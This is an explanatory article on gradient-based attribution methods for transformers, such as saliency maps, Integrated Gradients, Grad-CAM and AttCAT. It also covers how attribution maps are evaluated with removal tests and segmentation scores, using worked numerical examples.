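# Gradient-based attribution for transformers: how the methods work and which design choices matter

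## What does a gradient say about a transformer's prediction?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single prediction of a trained neural network. An attribution method takes one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and one number in the network's output, such as the score for "zebra". It gives each part of the input a number, called an attribution, for how much that part mattered to the output. The attributions laid out over the input form an attribution map. Gradient-based methods compute attributions by differentiation, with the same backpropagation procedure used to train networks. They need little compute because a single backward pass is often enough.

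Researchers first developed these methods on convolutional networks, the image models that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Transformers are now the main models in language processing and much of vision, and they have many more places to take a derivative. The results differ depending on the place, so it helps to know what is inside a transformer before choosing where to differentiate.

### The parts of a transformer

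A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are vectors of fixed length. In text, a token is a word or a fragment of one. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts the picture into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and maps that list linearly to a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 tokens. ViT also adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because it would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. Most experiments on attribution for transformers use some version of ViT. The "Base" size has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 86 million parameters.

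Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. These vectors are the layer's token features. In early layers, each vector contains information about little more than its own patch. In later layers, it also contains information from other patches, so the vector at position 40 no longer represents patch 40 alone. Any map that uses a late layer's token features to show a result on patch 40 relies on the vector at position 40 still corresponding to that patch.

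The absorbing happens in self-attention. From each token's vector, the layer computes three others by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key measures how well the two match. A softmax then exponentiates token $i$'s match numbers and divides each by their total, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The results are the attention weights. They form a matrix $A$ whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the share that token $i$ draws from token $j$, and token $i$ receives the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this as

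$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The division keeps the dot products from growing so large that the softmax has almost no gradient left. A layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own learned maps, and each of them is a head. ViT-Base has 12 heads in every layer, so one image produces 144 attention matrices.

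The other half of a layer is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, describes the division of labour: attention works across the sequence, and the MLP works across the features of one token. Both halves have a residual connection, which means that the layer adds its result to the incoming vector and does not replace it. A good part of the signal therefore travels upward without passing through attention at all, and attention weights alone cannot account for it. Before each half, a LayerNorm step subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. With $z_\ell$ for the token features after layer $\ell$, and MSA for self-attention with multiple heads, a ViT layer is

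$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell .$$

To classify an image, the network must reduce 196 patch vectors to one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra learned vector, the class token or [CLS], at the front of the sequence. It collects information from the patches through attention, and the classifier uses only its final vector. Averaging the final patch vectors, called global average pooling, works about as well. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT among the models with a class token, and Swin Transformer and CPVT among those that average. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, uses an attentional pooler. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) describes this pooler as an additional attention layer in which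 a single learned query attends to the final patch vectors.

The choice between a class token and average pooling matters more for attribution than for accuracy. In a class-token model, the patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect the output. The gradient with respect to them is therefore exactly zero, and a method that uses it to map patch features returns an empty map. With average pooling, every patch vector contributes to the output.

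The last step is a linear layer that produces one number per class, the logit. Another softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Language models do the same with one logit for every possible next token, and a mask stops each position from using later ones. The score is the single output number being explained, usually a logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) argue for using the logit rather than the probability, since a class's probability can rise simply because the other classes' logits fall. They make this argument about generating a typical image for a class, but it also applies to maps, where a map for the probability of "zebra" may mark patches that only lower the logit for "horse".

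### The gradient as local sensitivity

Write $S(x)$ for the score as a function of the input numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$. For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$S(x+\delta)\approx S(x)+\sum_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

The partial derivative $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other components stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these rates. In a linear model, the rates are the model's coefficients and are the same for every input, but in a deep network they hold only near the input where they were computed.

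Simonyan and colleagues built the saliency map on this approximation:

$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

For colour images, they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. They interpreted a high value as marking a pixel where the smallest change would affect the score most, and expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they turned the maps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, though their network had not been trained on bounding boxes. The gradient therefore carries information about where an object is, at least in a convolutional network.

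Words are discrete, so we differentiate with respect to each token's embedding vector instead of the word itself. This gives hundreds of partial derivatives per token, and we have to choose how to combine them into one number, for example by taking the length of the gradient vector or its dot product with the embedding. The same choice arises for image patches.

Sensitivity differs from contribution, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function of one variable, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero because the function has saturated, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Similarly, a network that classifies an image as a zebra with high confidence may barely respond to a small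 change in the stripes, even if the stripes led to that prediction.

Raw gradients are also noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gradually added a tiny amount of random noise to an image, too little to see or to change the network's classification, yet the partial derivatives at a single pixel varied widely. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem is worse in transformers, because attention heads and LayerNorm distort the gradient as it passes back through them.

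### From sensitivity to contribution

Input×Gradient multiplies each rate by the quantity it belongs to:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model $S=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the product $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$ is $w_ix_i$, which is what feature $i$ adds to the score. For a token with an embedding vector, the products are summed over the vector's entries. For a nonlinear model, taking a large step from $x$ to zero in the Taylor expansion gives $S(0)\approx S(x)-\sum_i x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$, so the products add up to roughly $S(x)-S(0)$. The error depends on how much the function bends between $x$ and zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution, however much the classifier depends on it. Sharp edges in the photograph can also show through in the product and make a map look more precise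 than the gradient behind it.

Their own method, SmoothGrad, deals with the noise. It adds random noise to the input many times over and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

On an Inception v3 image classifier, noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging the gradient over this noise gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the function. This does not hold for versions of the method that average absolute values instead. Blurring does not fix saturation. In the one-variable example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 around $x=2$ almost never reaches the sloping part below 1, so the average gradient stays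 at zero.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, goes and fetches the slope from where it is. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding. It then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

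For the saturated function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, so the method requires that many gradient computations.

The result came out right because of a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

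$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=S(x)-S(x').$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. If the baseline's score is near zero, they add up to approximately the input's score. This property is called completeness, though Ali and colleagues call it conservation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each attribution as a portion of the change in output, with every portion accounted for. A saliency map isn't guaranteed to satisfy completeness, since its values are rates of change and their sum has no particular meaning.

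Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each variable one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. Both attributions are complete, but they explain changes from different baselines. Input×Gradient is not complete here, because it gives each variable 1, for a total of 2. Completeness also doesn't rule out silly attributions, since a rule that assigned the entire score to the top-left patch would satisfy it.

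### The same score, differentiated in different places

The gradients so far were with respect to the input. Inside a transformer, one can also stop the backward pass earlier, for example at the attention weights. The smallest possible attention head is enough to show the consequences.

Take one query and two tokens. The query's match numbers with the two keys, before the softmax, are 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into the weights 0.731 and 0.269. At full weight, the first token's value would add 2 to the logit and the second token's value would add −1. The score is therefore

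$$0.731\times 2+0.269\times(-1)=1.193 .$$

The gradient with respect to the weights equals the two values, $(2,-1)$. Multiplying each weight by its gradient attributes 1.462 to the first token and −0.269 to the second. These sum to the output, 1.193, so the attribution is complete.

We can also take derivatives one step further back, at the match numbers. The derivative of the score with respect to match number $j$ is the weight of token $j$ times the difference between that token's value and the score. For the first token that is $0.731\times(2-1.193)=0.590$, and for the second it is $0.269\times(-1-1.193)=-0.590$. The derivatives sum to zero for any number of tokens, because adding the same amount to every match number leaves the softmax unchanged.

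| Differentiated with respect to | Gradient | Quantity times gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weights (0.731, 0.269) | (2, −1) | (1.462, −0.269) | 1.193 |
| values' effects on the logit (2, −1) | (0.731, 0.269) | (1.462, −0.269) | 1.193 |
| match numbers before softmax (1, 0) | (0.590, −0.590) | (0.590, 0) | 0.590 |

All of these gradients are correct. The derivative with respect to a weight describes raising that weight alone, which can't happen in a softmax because the weights must sum to one. The derivative with respect to a match number accounts for this constraint, so it includes the weight the second token loses when the first gains. Someone using the gradient alone as an attribution map would conclude from the first row that the first token matters twice as much as the second, and from the last row that they matter equally. In the middle row, both gradients are positive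 because a larger value from either token would raise the logit.

The example also shows that a gradient is reliable only for small changes. Lowering the first match number from 1 to 0 makes both weights 0.5 and reduces the score by 0.693, to 0.5, whereas the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of 0.590. Integrated Gradients along this path recovers the drop of 0.693 exactly. It assigns all of the drop to the first token and none to the second, whose match number doesn't change.

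Attributions that add up exactly can still fail to predict the effect of deleting a token. Without the second token, the softmax gives all the weight to the first, and the score rises by 0.807 to 2. This increase is three times the size of the −0.269 that the complete attribution assigned to the second token. Without the first token, the score falls by 2.193, but the attribution assigned that token only 1.462.

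### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map matches what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. People find a map plausible when it covers the zebra and leaves out the grass. But if a classifier has learned to recognise zebras partly by the grass, a faithful map will include the grass and look wrong to them.

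Early researchers often could not tell whether an odd-looking attribution map reflected a flaw in the method or the network's actual behavior. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye because they had no ground truth, and they acknowledge that the speckle in raw gradient maps might accurately show how the network classifies. If so, removing the speckle makes the map less accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar problem for tests that measure how much of the attribution falls inside a human-drawn box. In their image of a cabbage butterfly, the attributions also mark the leaf it sits on. A test using a box around the butterfly would count those pixels as errors, though the leaf may well have helped the prediction.

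More recent papers score the two qualities separately. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, report faithfulness in one set of tests and agreement with object outlines, which they treat as alignment with human perception, in another. The two can rank methods very differently. On the same image-and-text model, Bousselham and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, which weights token features by their gradients, with TextSpan, which uses no gradients and compares the model's internal features with a text description. Grad-CAM had the higher average overlap with object outlines, at 44.5% against 40.3%. TextSpan did much better when the parts of each image rated most relevant were hidden first, scoring 15.1 against Grad-CAM's 36.5, where lower is better. TextSpan also did better on two other measures of agreement with the same outlines, so the choice of overlap measure explains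 some of the conflict.

How well an attribution method agrees with an object's outline depends on the kind of outline used. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, some transformers and some convolutional. Grad-CAM and its relatives did best on most of the networks when the outline was a bounding box. Comparison with precise pixel masks showed that much of this lead came from the box being too lenient a test.

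The experiment with the hidden image parts is a removal test. It hides pieces of the input in the order that a map gives and tracks the model's output, so it bears on faithfulness and needs no human outlines. An ablation study of an explanation method switches off or varies one component of the method and measures what changes. The two are easy to confuse because researchers also say "ablating" a feature or a patch when they mean removing it from the input. Bousselham and colleagues do both in the same experiment. Their ablation study varies how many layers contribute to their method, LeGrad. They compare the variants by running a removal test on the resulting maps, so the ablation study can be no more trustworthy than the removal test.

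### The choices that define a method

A method can differentiate the score with respect to the input embeddings, the token features of some layer or the attention weights. It can use the gradient alone as the map, as LeGrad does, or multiply it by the embeddings, features or weights themselves, as Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM do. Generic Attention Explainability (GAE) multiplies the gradient by the attention weights.

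An attribution method can keep negative gradients or set them to zero with a ReLU, a step called clipping and written $(\cdot)^+$. In the two-token head, clipping turns $(2,-1)$ into $(2,0)$, so the map no longer shows that the second token lowered the score. The method can take its gradients and token features from the last layer, a middle layer or all layers. If it uses all layers, it needs a rule for combining them. It can also change the backward pass, for instance by treating the attention weights as constants during differentiation. In the two-token head, the gradient then no longer flows through the match numbers, only through the values, while the prediction stays at 1.193.

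## How is an explanation tested by removing parts of the input?

Researchers compare these design choices mainly with removal tests. If a map is right about which patches mattered, hiding those patches should damage the prediction more than hiding others. The original version is called pixel flipping, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats most later ones, including those for text, as variations on it. For an image classifier, the steps are:

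1. Run the model on the intact image, choose a class and compute the attribution map for it.
2. Rank the patches by attribution.
3. Hide the top 10% of the patches and run the model again, then hide the top 20%, and so on. The map stays fixed.
4. Record the output at each step. For one image this can be the score or probability of the class, and for a dataset it can be accuracy.
5. Plot the output against the hidden share and take the area under the curve.

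Write $x^{(k)}$ for the input after step $k$, with $x^{(0)}$ intact, and $f$ for the recorded output. With equal steps, the area is roughly the average of the recorded values:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr).$$

The attributions enter this formula only through their ranking. Doubling all of them changes nothing, and neither does any other change that keeps the order. (A newer measure, the SaCo coefficient, takes the sizes into account too.)

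### The positive and the negative test

Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, hiding from 0 to 90% of each image and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. In the positive test they hid the most relevant parts first, so accuracy should fall early and a low area is good. A high area is good in the negative test, where they hid the least relevant parts first and accuracy should fall later. On a ViT-B/16, LeGrad scored 15.06 in the positive test and 50.24 in the negative test. These results fit the main text's description of the tests, which the paper's supplement reverses.

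They computed each map either for the class that the model predicts or for the true class. With the true class, LeGrad improved to 13.97 and 52.27. Rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers and doesn't depend on the class, scored the same both times. The improvement probably comes from images that the model gets wrong. For these images, a map for the true class ranks the evidence for the right answer highly, so the negative test removes that evidence later.

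Mehri and colleagues also report results for predicted and true classes. In their tests, though, the choice affects how they count accuracy, so even a random order of patches gets a different score with each. With predicted classes, accuracy is the share of images on which the model still gives its original answer, so the curve starts at 100%.

### How two maps can swap places

Suppose an image has four patches: a zebra's head, its flank, grass and sky. The model's score for "zebra" gets 60 points if the head, the flank or both are visible, and 40 more if the grass is visible. The sky adds nothing, so the intact image scores 100. Map A ranks the patches head, flank, grass, sky, while map B ranks them head, grass, flank, sky.

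| Patches hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, map A | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Positive test, map B | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Negative test, map A | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 64 |
| Negative test, map B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 72 |

Map A does better in the positive test (48 against 52, where lower is better), and map B does better in the negative test (72 against 64, where higher is better). The head and the flank are substitutes, so the score falls quickly only when both are hidden. A map therefore does better in the positive test if it ranks them first and second. In the negative test, either one is enough to keep the score up with few patches, so it is better to rank the grass second.

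This can't happen if each patch simply adds a fixed amount to the score. The patches that remain after hiding the top $k$ are exactly the ones that the negative test hides when it leaves the top $k$ visible, so the two scores add up to that of the intact image. The averages of the two tests would then always sum to 100, and a map that gained in one would gain equally in the other. Here they sum to 112 for map A and 124 for map B. A swap between the tests is therefore a sign that the patches interact, at least when the recorded output is a score. (Accuracy adds an interaction of its own, because an answer flips at a threshold.)

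The positive and negative tests can also rank methods differently in practice. On ViT-bigG/14, the largest model that Bousselham and colleagues tested, TextSpan did better than LeGrad in the negative test (63.32 against 62.62, where higher is better), but LeGrad did better in the positive test (21.33 against 21.96, where lower is better).

These numbers are hard to judge without reference points. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two, a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. In the zebra example, a random order averages 60 in both tests, so both maps beat it in both. Map B has the best possible negative score. The best positive score is 44, and it requires hiding the grass first, although the animal accounts for more points, because hiding the grass removes 40 points at once, whereas hiding the head removes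 none until the flank is hidden too.

### The same test under other names

*RISE* (2018) introduced the names deletion and insertion. Deletion is the positive test with the class probability as the recorded output, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most relevant pixels first. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is good. Insertion is the negative test run backwards. If both use the same filler, revealing only the top 30% of pixels gives the same image as hiding the bottom 70%, so the areas are equal.

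Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, call the positive order most influential first (MIF) and the negative order least influential first (LIF). They found that the ranking of attribution methods could depend on the order and on the filler, and they proposed Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), which combines the two orders by measuring the gap between their curves. A wider gap is better. A random order has the same expected curve in both directions, so its expected gap is zero whatever the filler.

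Mehri and colleagues turn MIF around so that high is good everywhere:

$$\mathrm{MIF}_{\text{norm}}=100-\mathrm{MIF},\qquad \mathrm{SRG}=\frac{\mathrm{LIF}+\mathrm{MIF}_{\text{norm}}}{2}.$$

The "MIF deletion accuracy" in their results is the normalised version. On ViT-Base with ImageNet images, GAE scores 58.2 and a random order scores 26.5, so average accuracy during deletion was 41.8% with GAE and 73.5% with the random order. A reader used to the positive test in the LeGrad paper could easily mistake the higher score for the worse one.

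The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures how far the output has fallen, on average, when the most relevant parts go first:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[f(x)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

A higher score is better. Papers use the metric's name loosely. Mehri and colleagues reserve it for the version that records probability, which picks up smaller changes, and call the version that is more robust to outliers "accuracy". In *Grad-SAM*, a method for the language model BERT, Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) measure the change in accuracy at a single point, after masking the top 20% of the words.

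Barkan and colleagues also run the opposite experiment, keeping only the top 20% of the words (30% for the IMDB film reviews) and masking the rest. They then compute the macro F1 score, which balances missed and false detections within each class and averages over the classes. A higher score is better, since the remaining words should be enough for the right answer. With the words that Grad-SAM ranked highest, BERT scored 0.949 on IMDB, compared with 0.957 on the full reviews. This test is equivalent to one point on an insertion curve, so it can't distinguish maps that select the same words but rank them differently.

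Applied to the two zebra maps, with the same filler throughout, the measures give:

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, deletion, MIF | 48 | 52 | low |
| Normalised MIF | 52 | 48 | high |
| AOPC | 52 | 48 | high |
| Negative test, insertion, LIF | 64 | 72 | high |
| Score with only the top 50% kept | 60 | 100 | high |
| SRG | 58 | 60 | high |

SRG favours map B here, but that result depends on the values in this example. If the animal were worth 80 and the grass 20, SRG would favour map A, with 64 against 60 for map B, and the positive and negative tests would still disagree.

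### What replaces the hidden parts

Most networks need a value for every pixel, so a hidden patch has to be filled with something else. The simplest filler is a constant colour. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports that *RISE* replaces deleted pixels with black or the average pixel, and starts insertion from a blurred copy of the image. Blurring removes detail but leaves large shapes and colours, so an insertion curve that starts from a blurred image measures what the detail adds.

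Blücher and colleagues compare five fillers:

- the average colour of the dataset
- pixels from a randomly chosen training image
- a single colour sampled from the image itself
- inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap
- a diffusion model that generates plausible content for the gap

The first two fillings ignore the rest of the image and the other three use it, but each has a problem. A grey square is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph. A training image or a diffusion model gives more natural content, but that content may show another class, and averaging over several fillings multiplies the computation. Inpainting a gap in a zebra's flank may also restore some of the stripes.

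The tester also chooses the size and shape of the regions. To measure the effect of each choice, Blücher and colleagues hid regions in random order and averaged the probability of the original class. The filler made the largest difference, with an interquartile range of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the number of regions (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037). Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same filler, and a random baseline needs the same filler too.

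Many transformers accept sequences of different lengths, so patches can be removed instead of painted black. Mehri and colleagues drop the hidden patches from the input and keep the original position embeddings for the rest, which preserves the information about where each remaining patch belongs. They call this true token masking and give three reasons for it. First, painting a patch black changes little if the patch was already mostly black, as in a black drawing on white paper. Second, the model may use a patch's position in the sequence for computations that have little to do with that part of the image, and it can still do so when the patch is black. Third, black squares can create artefacts that did not appear in the training data.

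True removal isn't neutral either. The softmax redistributes the missing tokens' attention among the remaining ones, as in the two-token head, and the model may have seen few short sequences in training. Removal also works only for models that allow tokens to be left out.

For text, the usual filler is a mask token, a reserved token that stands for a missing word. This suits BERT reasonably well because it was pre-trained partly to guess masked words. Some researchers set the embedding to zero instead, which is closer to painting a patch of an image black.

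### Models that generate text

Accuracy is hard to measure when a model answers in free text. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026), which extends attention gradients to models that describe images word by word, gives the example of a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird. With part of the photograph hidden, the model may answer "a bird", which is correct but less specific. A metric that counts matching words gives this answer a very low score, and the paper found that a metric based on similarity of meaning scored it too highly.

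They avoid the problem by holding the answer fixed. For a reference answer $y$ of $T$ tokens and an image $I$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid I)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},I)\right),$$

where $P(y_t\mid y_{<t},I)$ is the probability that the model gives to the next correct token, given the image and the correct tokens so far. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If hiding part of the image halves both probabilities, the perplexity rises to 4.

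Some answers are hard to predict even with the whole image, for instance because they contain rare words. Bousselham and colleagues therefore divide by the perplexity on the intact image $I_0$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}^{\text{norm}}(p)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid I_p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid I_0)},$$

where $I_p$ is the image with $p$% of its pixels replaced by the dataset's mean pixel. In the example the ratio is 2. They take the area under this ratio from 0 to 90% hidden, on 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs.

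Perplexity rises as the model gets worse, so the desired result of each test reverses. A good explanation now gives a high area under the curve in the positive and deletion tests, and a low area in the negative and insertion tests.

With this normalisation, if hiding pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. On the model BakLLaVA, the maps from DEX-AR scored 18.10 in the positive test with ImageNet images, so hiding the top-ranked pixels made the answers far less likely. On Florence-2, a smaller model, all eight methods scored below 0.9 in the same test, and the best reached 0.85. Taken at face value, these scores mean that hiding the top-ranked pixels made the correct answer slightly more likely. The ranking of the methods on Florence-2 therefore gives little information about which of them found the evidence that the model used.

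### Tests that remove nothing

Completeness error checks whether the attributions add up to the score. Mehri and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CE}=\Bigl|\,f(x)-\sum_i a_i\Bigr|,$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of input feature $i$. Low is good. Unlike the removal tests, it depends on the sizes of the attributions and not on their order. It therefore makes no sense for maps like LeGrad's, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

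Mehri and colleagues use it as a sanity check on 100 ImageNet images, with the logit of the predicted class as the score. Integrated Gradients is complete in theory, but its error averaged 6.2 over seven models because of the combination of LayerNorm and an all-zero baseline. LayerNorm divides out the scale of its input, so along the line from zero to the input, its output changes abruptly very close to zero and barely changes over most of the rest. A sum over 50 points misses the abrupt change. The error thus revealed a numerical failure that is not apparent from the formula for Integrated Gradients. A low error is much less informative, since a complete map can still credit the wrong patches.

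Segmentation scores compare the map with an outline of the object drawn by people. The most common one is intersection over union (IoU). It turns the map into a yes-or-no mask $P$ by applying a threshold, and divides the area that $P$ shares with the human mask $M$ by the area that the two cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap M|}{|P\cup M|}.$$

Higher is better for this and all the other segmentation scores. Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on 4,276 ImageNet images with object outlines. They rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.5, so a single extreme patch can push the rest of the object below the threshold. For DEX-AR, Bousselham and colleagues tried 20 thresholds on each image and kept the one with the highest IoU. This avoids depending on a single threshold, but it uses the human mask to choose the threshold, so the result is the best overlap that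 the map could reach.

Other scores need no threshold. Soft IoU puts the attributions straight into the formula:

$$\text{soft-IoU}=\frac{\sum_i a_iM_i}{\sum_i a_i+\sum_i M_i-\sum_i a_iM_i},$$

with $M_i=1$ inside the outline and 0 outside. The Energy Pointing Game gives the percentage of the map's total that falls inside the outline, $100\sum_i a_iM_i/\sum_i a_i$. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes the same ratio, without the factor of 100, as Relevance Mass Accuracy. A map that marks only the zebra's eye gets a perfect 100 in the Energy Pointing Game and an IoU close to zero. On the model PaliGemma, DEX-AR had a slightly higher IoU than Grad-CAM (23.55 against 22.55), but Grad-CAM put more of its total inside the outlines (26.95% against 20.43%).

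Average precision uses only the ranking, as the removal tests do. For each pixel or patch on the object, it takes the share of the ranking up to and including that point that lies on the object, then averages these shares. In the zebra example, the human outline contains the head and the flank. Map A ranks them first and second and scores a perfect 1.0. Map B ranks the grass second and scores 0.83, although the model does use the grass and map B did better in the negative test.

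All the segmentation scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. When Bousselham and colleagues asked which pixels led the model LLaVA to produce the word "train", the map centred on the railway tracks. They suspect that LLaVA had learned to associate tracks with trains, but the tracks would count as an error under every segmentation score.

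## How are gradients of token features and attention weights turned into a map?

A program can stop backpropagation anywhere in a network, but in transformers, attribution methods usually stop it at the token features or the attention weights. In one layer of ViT-Base, the gradient with respect to the token features has 768 numbers for each of 197 tokens. The gradient with respect to the attention weights has 12 matrices of 197 by 197 entries, one per head. An attribution method has to reduce either gradient to a map of 196 attributions, one per patch.

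### Gradients of token features

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, where a layer holds a grid of positions with many channels. Bousselham and colleagues adapted it to ViT by treating tokens as positions and the entries of their vectors as channels. Let $z_{ik}$ be entry $k$ of token $i$'s vector in the chosen layer. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over the $n$ tokens, which gives one weight per channel, and then uses these weights to add up each token's channels:

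$$w_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_{ik}},\qquad a_i=\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,z_{ik}\Bigr)^+ .$$

A positive $w_k$ means that raising channel $k$ everywhere would raise the score, so patches with large values in such channels get high attributions. The ReLU acts on the sum over channels, after positive and negative contributions have offset each other, so it differs from clipping the gradients.

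The averaging throws away the information about where the gradient was. Suppose there are two patches and one channel, both patches have the value 1, and their gradients are 2 and 0. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both patches an attribution of 1, even though a small change to the second patch's vector wouldn't affect the score. HiResCAM, which also comes from convolutional networks, skips the averaging and multiplies each token's features by that token's own gradient:

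$$a_i=\sum_k z_{ik}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_{ik}} .$$

It gives the two patches 2 and 0. This is Input×Gradient applied to a hidden layer. If the classifier acts linearly on the average of the patch vectors, every patch has the same gradient and the two methods agree apart from the ReLU. *CDAM*, short for *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023), also multiplies token features by their gradients. Two variants of CDAM average the maps over slightly altered tokens, much as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average over altered inputs.

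In a class-token model, the patch vectors leaving the last layer have zero gradient, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM can use them. Bousselham and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM results from layer 8 of ViT-B/16. They also had to decide whether to include the class token, which convolutional networks don't have, when averaging the gradient. Including it raised the segmentation score on OpenImagesV7 from 8.18 to 8.72, an improvement they call marginal. That score is an IoU computed from points that annotators marked as on or off an object. The removal tests showed larger changes. The negative test score rose from 41.29 to 45.26, and the positive test score, where lower is better, fell from 24.20 to 22.86. Two papers can therefore report Grad-CAM baselines that differ by four points even if both implemented the method reasonably.

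AttCAT combines features, gradients and attention. Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, argue that attention weights alone are inadequate because they ignore the size of the features. A token can receive a large share of the attention while its vector adds almost nothing. AttCAT therefore computes the HiResCAM product in every layer, multiplies it by the token's attention weight and adds up the layers:

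$$a_i=\sum_\ell \alpha_i^\ell\sum_k z_{ik}^\ell\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_{ik}^\ell},$$

where $\alpha_i^\ell$ is the attention weight of token $i$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. Qiang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across several architectures, datasets and tasks. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), a later method for text classifiers, first subtracts the features of a reference text that barely activates the class being explained. The reference does a similar job to the baseline in Integrated Gradients, since the map then explains how the text differs from one that has little to do with the class.

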